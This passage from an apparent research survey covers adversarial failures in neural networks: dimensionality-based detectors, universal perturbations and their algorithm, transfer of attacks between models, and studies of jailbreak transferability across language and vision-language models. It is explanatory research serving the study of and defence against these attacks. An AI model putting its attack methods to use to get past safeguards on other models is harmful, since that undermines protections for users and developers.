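If failure regions have an unusual number of dimensions, a detector might recognise a failing input by measuring the dimension around it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed a measure based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, while in a solid it takes in eight times as many. The growth rate therefore reveals the dimension. For a point $x$ whose $i$-th nearest neighbour is at distance $r_i$, their estimate from $k$ neighbours is

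$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1},$$

which is high when the neighbours are all at about the same distance.

Ma and colleagues estimated local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how many dimensions the data around an input seems to fill, from the activations in each layer of a network. Adversarial examples had higher values than normal images, especially in deeper layers, and a detector trained on these values generally beat earlier detectors on five kinds of attack. Ma and colleagues explain that normal images lie on a low-dimensional surface, while an attack can push an image off that surface in any direction. But the estimate is based on an input's distances to normal images, so a high value shows that the input is positioned unusually relative to them, not how many directions from it lead to failure.

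Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, then varied how confident the attack made the network in its wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of low-confidence examples from one well-known attack but only 43% of medium-confidence examples, even after training on that same attack and setting. A property of the failure region should be at least as detectable deep inside the region, where the network is more confident in its wrong answer, as near the edge. Training the detector on a mixture of confidence levels reduced its detection of low-confidence examples to 45%.

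The detector also missed many attacks made on a different network. In one high-confidence test on MNIST, it caught 31% of them, and the target network misclassified nearly all the rest. These results are strong evidence that the measure is not a general sign of failure regions, though they don't show that the regions are scattered.

*CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) revived the measure for prompts to language models. Estimates for single tokens worked poorly because a token's neighbours were often common words with little meaning. *CurvaLID* instead gives each whole prompt one vector, taken from a small network trained to tell collections of harmless prompts apart, and combines the vector's dimension estimate with a measure of how sharply meaning shifts from word to word. The resulting detector caught about 99% of adversarial prompts, which makes it useful for filtering. But the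 estimate again compares an input with its neighbours, so it doesn't measure how many ways of changing a harmless prompt lead to a jailbreak.

### The dimension of everything a network calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, wherever they lie. They started with random noise and adjusted it until the network was confident that it showed, say, a cat. After collecting many such samples, they computed the *participation ratio*,

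$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in $m$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is $m$.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. On ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. The samples looked like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class fills so much of the input space that every image lies close to every other class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report attack results consistent with this. Forcing one chosen wrong label took only modestly larger changes than causing any error, and the gap narrowed as image size increased.

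But a high participation ratio doesn't show that a class forms one contiguous region. Random noise varies about equally in every direction, so its ratio is close to the maximum. If a small adjustment to the noise is enough to make the network classify it as a cat, the adjusted samples stay almost as varied as the noise, even if the images classified as cats lie in thousands of separate pockets. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, had as high a ratio for a caption of random letters as for real descriptions.

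Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that better resisted attacks had lower ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. Noise also had to be changed much more before these networks classified it confidently, and samples that began as unrelated noise ended up differing mainly along a few hundred directions. The confident errors of robust networks are therefore more concentrated than a standard network's. For the classes with the lowest ratios, some of the samples were recognisable as deer, dogs or horses.

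## One change that breaks many inputs: universal perturbations

Tramèr and colleagues counted the directions that lead to failure from one image at a time. If every image had its own unrelated directions, a developer would have to block them image by image. Goodfellow and colleagues could use one direction to make their classifier of 3s and 7s fail, but they had to reverse it for one of the two digits. A *universal perturbation* is a stricter case because an attacker adds the same change to every image without first looking at it.

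### Finding a universal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined the term with two conditions. Let $\hat{k}(x)$ be the label a network gives to image $x$. A change $v$ is universal if

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_x\left(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\right) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The first condition limits the size of the change to $\xi$. The second sets a minimum *fooling rate*, the share of images whose label changes. With $\delta = 0.2$, for example, the same $v$ must change the label of at least 80% of images.

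Their search builds $v$ up gradually:

1. Start with $v = 0$ and a set of training images.
2. Take an image $x$. If adding $v$ does not yet change its label, find the smallest extra change that pushes $x+v$ across the decision boundary, and add it to $v$.
3. If $v$ is now too large, replace it with the nearest vector within the limit.
4. Continue through the images, several times if necessary, until $v$ reaches the target fooling rate.

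A step that makes the model misclassify one image could undo the effect on earlier images. The search therefore succeeds only if the changes required for different images are compatible.

They turned out to be surprisingly compatible. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues searched for perturbations using 10,000 ImageNet photographs, letting each pixel value change by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is barely visible. They then tested each perturbation on 50,000 other photographs, using the network it came from and five others.

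| Network used to compute the perturbation | Fooling rate on that network | Range on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

Later methods fooled models on an even larger share of images. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists one that fooled VGG-16 on 97.4% of images.

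Even with only 500 images, the search found a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new photographs. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least half had no image in that set. The perturbation must therefore have exploited something that classes have in common.

Each network had more than one universal perturbation. Shuffling the training images and rerunning the search produced a different one each time, and any two of the five compared were nearly perpendicular. A network trained to resist one of them may therefore still be vulnerable to the others.

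### What the boundaries near different images have in common

The smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary meets the boundary at a right angle. The direction of this change is called the *normal*, and it shows which way the boundary faces near that image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the normals near many images, scaled each to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. They calculated the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the columns line up with each of a series of mutually perpendicular directions, from strongest to weakest.

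For a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals to the decision boundary are parallel, so the matrix of normals has only one nonzero singular value. If the normals pointed in random directions, the singular values would fall off slowly. For CaffeNet they fell off quickly, so a few directions account for much of the variation among normals near different images.

To test whether those directions cause failures, the researchers drew a random vector from the subspace spanned by the 100 strongest. They gave it a length of 2,000, compared with about 50,000 for a typical image, and added it to images they had not used to find the subspace. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of them. A random vector of the same length from the whole input space, which has about 150,000 dimensions, fooled it on only 10%. The perturbation from their search fooled it on 85% at this length, because the search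 picks the best direction available instead of a random one.

The 38% fooling rate is a stronger result than it looks. If each image had a single flat boundary near it, half of all random vectors would point away from that boundary, so the rate could not exceed 50% even if the subspace contained every normal. But the test doesn't measure how much of each normal lies outside the 100 directions, and those parts could differ from image to image.

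### The curvature account

The follow-up paper *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) examines whether flat boundaries could explain these results. It measures lengths in units of the distance from an image to its nearest error. It proves that if the boundary near each image is flat and the normals lie almost entirely in $m$ dimensions, some vector with a length of order $\sqrt{m}$ fools most images when an attacker may either add or subtract it. Random noise needs a length of order $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the whole input space.

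This works well for a linear classifier with $L$ classes, whose normals span only $L-1$ dimensions. But the normals of deep networks typically need more dimensions than there are classes, so the theorem allows universal perturbations to be much larger than the ones researchers find. The theorem also lets the attacker choose the perturbation's sign for each image, while a true universal perturbation is the same for every image.

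Their second theorem assumes curved boundaries instead of flat ones. If an image is at distance 1 from a flat boundary, a step parallel to the boundary never crosses it, however long. If the boundary instead bends around the image like a circle of radius 10, a sideways step of $\sqrt{10^2-9^2}$, or about 4.4, crosses it in either direction. The researchers call this kind of bending *positive curvature*.

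The theorem assumes that there is a subspace of $m$ dimensions, the same one for almost all images, in which the boundary has a positive curvature of at least $\kappa$ along most directions. If so, some single vector of length at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

fools at least a share $1-\delta-\beta$ of images, where $\beta$ is the share of directions in the subspace that may lack the required curvature. The more sharply the boundary bends, the smaller the universal perturbation can be. The proof also implies that an attacker doesn't need to search for the vector, since a random one from the subspace will usually work.

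The researchers checked this on LeNet, a small network they trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how the boundary curves near 100 images, averaged the measurements and kept the most positively curved directions. On new images, the boundary was also positively curved along most of these directions. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of images. Random noise would have to be five times as long to fool it on most images. The 2016 search achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse on the same network.

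A rate of 85% is hard to explain with one flat boundary per image, which would limit the rate to 50%. But a network with ten classes has several boundaries near each image, and a vector that points away from one may cross another. Cross-sections of the boundary are more direct evidence of curvature. For both LeNet and CaffeNet, the boundary bent sharply along universal perturbations, even though the 2016 search doesn't use curvature to find them. Along random directions, the boundary was almost flat. This is compatible with the roughly flat boundaries that Ford and colleagues inferred from noise, because random noise has only a small component along the few curved directions.

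### Perturbations as features of a class

Universal perturbations may also work because they contain features the network uses to recognize a particular class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their perturbation changed GoogLeNet's label for most of the photographs to one of a few "dominant" labels, even though the search for the perturbation didn't target those labels.

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* connects this to curvature. Its experiments added increasing amounts of one striped pattern, a direction of high positive curvature, to different CIFAR-10 images and measured a network's score for "frog". The score rose in almost the same way whatever the starting image, until the network labeled a picture of a deer, overlaid with faint stripes, as a frog. The network seems to use the amount of this pattern as evidence for "frog" in ordinary frog pictures as well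 as altered ones.

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) compared a network's full list of class scores for three inputs: an image, a universal perturbation that pushed images towards "sea lion", and the two added together. The scores for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the image. The image acted as little more than noise to the network, although a person would see mainly the image. In contrast, perturbations made for a single image produced scores on their own that had little to do with the scores for the sum, so they seem to work only in combination with the image they were made for.

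The two accounts can both be true. Curvature explains why a small step is enough, and the feature account explains why the network is sensitive to those directions.

### Whether failures of single images lie along the shared directions

A universal perturbation shows that most images have a failure in the same direction, but each image may also have failures in other directions, some of them closer. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) reports that universal perturbations on ImageNet typically change pixel values by up to 10, whereas changes of 2 are often enough to do considerable damage when fitted to each image. The direction of the closest failures therefore depends at least partly on the image.

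In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) attacked each MNIST test image separately and calculated the singular values of the resulting perturbations. For an ordinary network, the values fell quickly, and a random vector from the five strongest directions fooled the network on 36% of other images. For an adversarially trained network, the values fell more slowly, and such a vector fooled the network on 1.7% of other images. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the perturbations for single images have no shared direction in the adversarially trained network.

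The 1.7% exaggerates the contrast, because an adversarially trained network resists most changes of a given size in any direction. But the slower fall in the singular values suggests that the remaining failures are more varied. Adversarial training may remove the shared failures first and leave those specific to each image. Salvatore and colleagues' result on robust networks seems to conflict with this, but it concerns altered noise, not the changes that make a network misclassify a real image.

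Gupta and colleagues also found that flat boundaries explain more than the curvature account suggests. In the ordinary network, a flat surface closely fit 38 of the 81 boundaries they tested between pairs of digits. They then removed the nonlinear parts of ImageNet networks and calculated one perturbation per class from the weights, without using any images. These perturbations fooled the original networks on 34% to 51% of images, well below the rates from the 2016 search, even though the attacker knew each image's class.

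The fooling rate varies widely between classes. On VGG-16, these perturbations had an average fooling rate of 46%, but the rate was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, measured how much useful information universal and per-image perturbations contain. They gave each training image a random new label, added a perturbation that made an existing network predict that label, and trained a new network on the results. Only the perturbations linked the images to their new labels. The new network correctly classified 74.5% of ordinary test images, drawn from ten classes, when trained with per-image perturbations, but only 23.2% when trained with universal ones.

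So single-image perturbations use many patterns that help to recognise real objects, while universal ones use only a small part of these. Accuracy was between 57% and 61% when groups of two to eight images shared a perturbation, and fell to 22% with groups of 32. Some failure directions may therefore be common to a few images but not all.

### Training universal perturbations away

If failures share directions, one repair might remove many of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on VGG-F, a network that their universal perturbation had fooled on 93.7% of images. They computed ten universal perturbations, added one to each of about half the training images, and trained the network for five more passes through the data. They then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network, which fooled it on 76.2% of images.

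A second round, with ten new perturbations computed for the repaired network, left the fooling rate at 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%. The paper does not report how well the original ten perturbations still worked, so the network may have learned to resist those ten without becoming much safer against others.

The 2017 analysis gives a reason to expect this. The curved subspace contains many nearly perpendicular universal perturbations, and training on a few of them leaves the network vulnerable to the rest. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018), Mummadi, Brox and Metzen suspected that the network had overfitted to a fixed set of perturbations, so they computed new ones at every training step, each shared by up to 64 images.

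This worked much better. Mummadi and colleagues measured how large a universal perturbation had to be to make a network misclassify 75% of images. For a CIFAR-10 network, the required size rose from 14.9 to 22.7, out of 255, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. It rose to 44.1 if they accepted a fall in accuracy from 93% to 90%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it rose from 8.4 to 25.6, which is large enough to be clearly visible, while accuracy fell from 78% to 73%.

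Shafahi and colleagues reduced the computation needed for training by keeping a single perturbation and updating it alongside the network. They attacked the trained networks with newly computed universal perturbations and with perturbations fitted to each image, changing each pixel value by at most 8. The table gives the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks.

| Training method | Ordinary images | Universal attack | Attack fitted to each image |
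|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Universal adversarial training | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Adversarial training on each image | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |

Universal adversarial training almost eliminated the failures that one perturbation could cause across all images, and accuracy fell only slightly. But an attacker who tailored the perturbation to each image still caused errors on 83% of them. This is the clearest evidence that the shared directions account for only some of the failures. On ImageNet, a harder dataset, the same training raised AlexNet's accuracy under universal attack from 3.9% to 42.0% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 56.4% to 49.5%.

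Mummadi and colleagues found a similar split in networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Training on shared perturbations protected the networks better against universal attacks than training on perturbations made for each image, but less well against attacks fitted to each image. They explain that a universal perturbation can only add patterns, such as the texture of vegetation. A perturbation made for one image can also erase features, such as the edge of a windowsill, because the attacker knows where they are. Training on universal perturbations therefore doesn't prepare a network for this kind of erasure.

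Training on one perturbation at a time can also protect some classes better than others. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a separate perturbation for each class, which improved both accuracy on unperturbed inputs and resistance to universal attacks.

A developer could instead try to remove the vulnerable directions from the input. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* tested a simple version by shrinking ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again before classification. Perturbations already made for the individual photographs had fooled the network every time, and the resizing reduced that to 42% of the time. But it also lowered accuracy from 58% to 48%, and making the same perturbations ten times as strong, which still left them largely imperceptible, raised their fooling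 rate to 88%.

### Vision-language models

Universal perturbations also affect newer models that process images together with text. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports single perturbations that work across different datasets, kinds of image, models and tasks. The models it tests include versions of CLIP and larger vision-language models. Many of the larger models use a CLIP encoder to process images, so some of this transfer may come from shared components rather than from separate models developing the same weakness.

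The attacks now extend beyond single images. *LAMP* (2026) learns universal perturbations for tasks with several images, and *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attacks captions as well as images. The text attack replaces a word in each caption with the same substitute, because an attacker can't add a faint pattern to a sentence. This is closer to a universal change to a prompt than any pattern of pixels is.

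A changed answer from a model that writes free text is also a weaker result than a changed label from a classifier. *VisInject* (2026) therefore scores disruption, where the answer changes, separately from injection, where the attacker's intended content appears in the answer. A perturbation that disrupts answers to many images shows a shared weakness, but it doesn't show that the attacker can choose what the model writes.

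Retraining these models by adversarial fine-tuning is effective, but it takes substantial computation and may not protect against every kind of attack, according to Fu's (2026) survey, *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*. *T-VSS* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a defence when the model is used. Mummadi and colleagues had criticised some earlier add-on defences for image classifiers because their designers assumed that the attacker wouldn't know about the defence. A fair test lets the attacker compute a new perturbation with the repair already in place, as in the test VGG-F failed in 2016.

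## Why different models fail on the same inputs

The universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for one network also fooled other networks on many photographs, which is an example of transfer.

Whether failures transfer between models bears on clustering because it is evidence of what causes them. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the data in a random order, so each network differs in some ways by chance. If two networks each failed on a random 1% of inputs, both would fail on only about one input in 10,000. A much larger overlap means that many of the failures come from something the networks have in common, such as their training data.

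Some overlap in failures is unsurprising, since two networks may both misread a smudged digit that a person would also misread. Shared failures on adversarial examples are more informative, because a person still sees the right answer and the attacker often tailors the change to one network.

### Boundaries that nearly coincide

Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. They trained a neural network and two simpler classifiers on MNIST digits. From each test image they moved in a straight line towards the nearest image of another digit, towards an adversarial example, or towards a random input that the model labeled differently. They recorded the distance at which each model's answer changed, and took the difference between two models' distances as the gap between their boundaries.

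For most pairs of models, the gap between their boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the boundary, even along the random lines.

In the adversarial direction, one neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 units from the image and 0.32 units from a second network's boundary. An attacker who moves the image about 20% farther than necessary to fool the first network will therefore typically fool the second too. When the second network had been adversarially trained, the gap between the boundaries grew to 0.63 units. The two distances still total only 2.27 units, well within the attack's budget of 5, so this training had hardly moved the boundary.

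Errors close to the decision boundary seem to transfer to other models less often. A search that stayed within the region around each image where the network is exactly linear found errors that transferred 17% of the time, compared with 95% for errors found by taking a large step along the gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues also caused shared errors without using a model. They averaged the images of 3s and the images of 7s separately, then shifted each image by 4 units along the line between the two averages. This cut a neural network's accuracy from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. The direction of the shift comes entirely from the data, so the data must be at least part of the reason these models fail together.

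They also constructed a task on which transfer fails. They added two pixels, each positive or negative, to the center of images of 3s and 7s. The pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A quadratic model can identify the digit from the product of the two pixels, but a linear model can't use that product and has to rely on the strokes.

Both models remained easy to fool, but an attack on one did not fool the other. On the original images, more than 60% of attacks on one model had also fooled the other. Two accurate models can therefore fail on quite different inputs if they rely on different features of the same images.

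### Features or bugs

Ordinary networks might share failures because the same fragile features are useful to all of them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this argument with a formal definition. A feature is any number $f(x)$ computed from an input $x$. With two classes labeled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and features scaled to have mean zero, a feature is useful if

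$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho$$

for some $\rho > 0$, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

for some $\gamma > 0$. A *non-robust feature* is useful but fails this second test.

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for a person to notice. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same features, so an attack that changes those features to indicate the wrong label can fool all of them.

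Ilyas and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether adversarial changes contain useful features. They slightly altered CIFAR-10 images so that a standard network assigned each one to a chosen wrong class, labeled the images with that class, and trained a new network on them. They chose the wrong classes either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the original class. Park and colleagues later used the random version to compare universal and per-image perturbations.

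The new training set looks mislabeled to a person, but a network trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test images when the labels were chosen at random and 43.7% when they followed a fixed rule. Guessing would score 10%, and a network trained normally scored 95.3%.

They then trained networks of five different designs on the fixed-rule images. The original network's adversarial examples transferred most often to the designs that learned most from these images, as the argument predicts.

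One objection is that the alterations may also contain faint traces of robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random version to such traces. They are less likely to explain the fixed-rule result, where each kind of object is always paired with the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible features would get almost every ordinary image wrong.

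*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that other adversarial examples contain no such features. Nakkiran attacked one network while requiring ten others, which differed only in their random starting weights, to keep giving the right answer. He then tested the resulting examples on new networks not used in the attack, and repeated the fixed-rule experiment.

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
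|---|---|---|
| Fooled the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Gave a new network the same wrong label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the altered ones | 23.7% | 2.5% |

His attack succeeded almost as often on its target network, but the errors it found were specific to that network, and training a new network on them did not help it recognize real objects.

Nakkiran also showed that fragility can arise when the data contain no fragile features. He trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A classifier for this task can withstand pixel changes of 0.9. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, pixel changes of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image.

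In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link they had proposed, since networks could learn nothing from the examples that don't transfer. The two sides disagree mainly about emphasis. Near a typical image, a network has some errors that other networks share and some that they don't.

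The search method affects how much models' failures appear to overlap. A standard attack follows the gradient, which partly reflects patterns in the data, so it finds many errors that models share. A collection of these errors may make models' failures look more alike overall than they are.

Researchers still don't agree on the mechanism. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* proposes that the alterations in the relabeling experiment instead combine many useful features that interfere with one another inside the network. In small artificial networks, increasing this overlap between features made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. This account can also explain transfer, but only if features overlap in similar ways in separately trained networks.

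### Jailbreaks and similar representations

The largest of these studies of transfer in language models is *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025). It covers 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They collected ten responses to each prompt from every model, about two million in total.

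Another language model scored how much harmful help each response gave, from 0 to 1. A jailbreak's *strength* on a model is the average of its ten scores, and its *success* is the highest of the ten. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both 0 and 1, so a test with one response per prompt would have misjudged many of these prompts.

To compare two models' representations, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts. They took the vector of activations at the last token of each prompt, four-fifths of the way through the model's layers, and listed the 100 other prompts with the closest vectors. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of all such neighbouring pairs in models A and B, the similarity of the models is

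$$\frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}.$$

If half of each prompt's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The measure depends only on which prompts are close together, so it can compare models with different numbers of activations. It uses no harmful prompts, so it doesn't directly measure how the models refuse.

The researchers then asked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts whether it will succeed on another, counting a best score of at least 0.5 as success. They measured the chance that a prompt that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than a prompt that failed on the second. Guessing would give 50%. They did this for all 380 ordered pairs of the 20 models and averaged the two directions for each pair.

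Strength predicted success better when the models were more similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This correlation could arise because similar models often come from the same developer, who may have used the same data and safety training for both. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly, by training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from another family on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them.

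In three pairs of models, a student model was trained to imitate a teacher. In the pair with the largest gain, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours per 100. After the training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student had higher success scores on the teacher in all three pairs. New jailbreaks optimised against the student also worked better on the teacher.

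This is causal evidence because the researchers changed only the student, while the teacher and the 10,329 prompts stayed the same. A common developer or training history can't explain a change that appeared during the experiment. The student also can't have copied the teacher's responses to jailbreaks, because it never saw any. Although it learned only from harmless answers, its weaknesses came to resemble the teacher's, and it became a better guide to which prompts would work against the teacher.

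The evidence is stronger for the effect of imitation than for the proposed mechanism. Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, but the transfer scores did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest that the curves differ because they measured similarity at a single layer, while a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model. Training a student on a third model's answers would help show whether the choice of teacher matters. The study also included only three pairs, with one training run each.

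### Failures that stay with one model

Transfer is far less common for images that jailbreak vision-language models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and tested more than 40 open models. They could always find an image that made the attacked model comply with many different harmful requests. But these images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model.

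An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight, but it did not jailbreak any model outside the group. Finding it took about as many steps as finding an image for a single model.

Only near-copies shared these failures. In one test, the models started from identical weights and differed only in that some had extra training data. An image made to attack one of them raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, while the targeted model scored 87.5%. In another test, the researchers made an image to attack a model after one pass through its training data, then trained the model further. After three passes, the image produced a score of about 40%, not far above the 30% it scored without an attack.

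Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that each model has a great many images of its own that make it fail. Ordinary further training stopped the images they had found from working, but each model they attacked had new ones. They do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and *X-Transfer Attacks* later reported image perturbations that affect several vision-language models.

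Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that whether an attack transfers between models depends on whether it changes the input or a model's internal vectors. Suppose two networks give identical outputs for every input, but one network's internal vectors are a rotated version of the other's. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But a change designed for one network's internal vectors has an unrelated effect when applied to the other's, because the same direction encodes something different in each network.

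For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the effect on the second network is as likely to help it as to harm it, and its average size relative to the effect on the first is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a language model, that is about 1.2%.

Among ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, changes to the image that fooled one classifier often fooled the others, but changes to internal layers mostly did not. Jailbreaks made by feeding optimised vectors directly into a language model in place of text rarely worked on independently developed models. They did work across 13 versions of one Llama model that had different amounts or kinds of additional training and whose internal vectors were nearly parallel.

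In the vision-language models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, a trained connector converts the image into vectors for the language model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues found that these vectors differed greatly from one model to another. Altering an image therefore affects the language model much like an internal change, rather than like a change to its text input. When Gupta and colleagues optimised the vectors after the connector instead of the image before it, the attacks did transfer between models.

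Text jailbreaks don't always transfer either. In the same paper, text optimised against two vision-language models jailbroke some of the other 14 models on up to 100% of requests and others on none. It tended to work best on models built on the same language model.

### Wrong answers in common

Models can also make the same mistakes on questions that nobody has altered. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. In one set of results, from 71 models, the two models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. In another, from 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

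Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for these factors. Models may therefore come to share more of their remaining mistakes as they improve.

Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone and some answer keys contain mistakes. Two models are counted as agreeing on an error whenever they both give the right answer to a question with a faulty key, and such questions make up a larger share of a better model's apparent errors.

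A 2026 test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found even closer agreement. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made their errors independently, a majority would be right on 99.6% of questions.

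When the 15 models failed, they often gave the same wrong answer, but all of them failed on only 1.6% of the questions.

In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that questions chosen to expose GPT-4o's weak spots were also hard for six other models. They searched for each model's weak spots separately, generating questions from Wikipedia and repeatedly moving towards passages similar to those that had already caused errors. They then gave the questions found for one model to the others. GPT-4o answered 60% of its own set correctly, and the other six models answered between 52% and 69% of that set correctly.

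The models' results matched much less closely on individual questions, where the correlation between two models was mostly between 0.37 and 0.58. The exception was GPT-4o mini on the questions found for GPT-4o, where the correlation was 0.92. For GPT-4o on the questions found for GPT-4o mini, it was only 0.42. Several models shared some groups of errors, such as those on culture and the arts, while other groups occurred mainly in one model.

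Shared mistakes also make failures harder to find. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. They found that the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Testers who rely on a language model to recognise failures will tend to miss the ones it shares with the model they are testing.

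### Shared failures can still be numerous

The evidence suggests that many failures have common causes, including fragile features of the data and similar representations. Much less is known about how many failures models share. The transfer rate is 90% whether two models have nine of their ten failures in common or nine million of their ten million. Tramèr and colleagues found that even with digit classifiers, an average image could be changed in about 25 separate directions that fooled both networks.

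The rates also depend on which failures researchers test. Angell and colleagues used 33 already known strategies, so strong transfer among them doesn't show how many remain undiscovered. One repair could remove many failures that share a cause, but only if it fixes that cause and not just the examples that revealed it.

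## Whether different jailbreaks share one internal cause

Two jailbreaks with no wording in common can work on a model in the same way. One may wrap a harmful request in a story, while another adds a string of meaningless characters to it. A language model turns every prompt into vectors of activations before it writes anything, and both jailbreaks might shift those vectors in the same direction. The failures would then share a cause, like those of the program that failed on multiples of 1,000 because of one faulty line.

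*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that a small classifier could tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts by their activations in all eight models tested. This doesn't show that the jailbreaks share one cause, because a classifier can learn to give several unrelated kinds of prompt the same label.

### Directions in activation space

A *direction* in activation space is a vector of length 1. The inner product of a model's activations with this vector measures how far the activations lie along that direction. Some directions track a concept, such as whether a statement is true.

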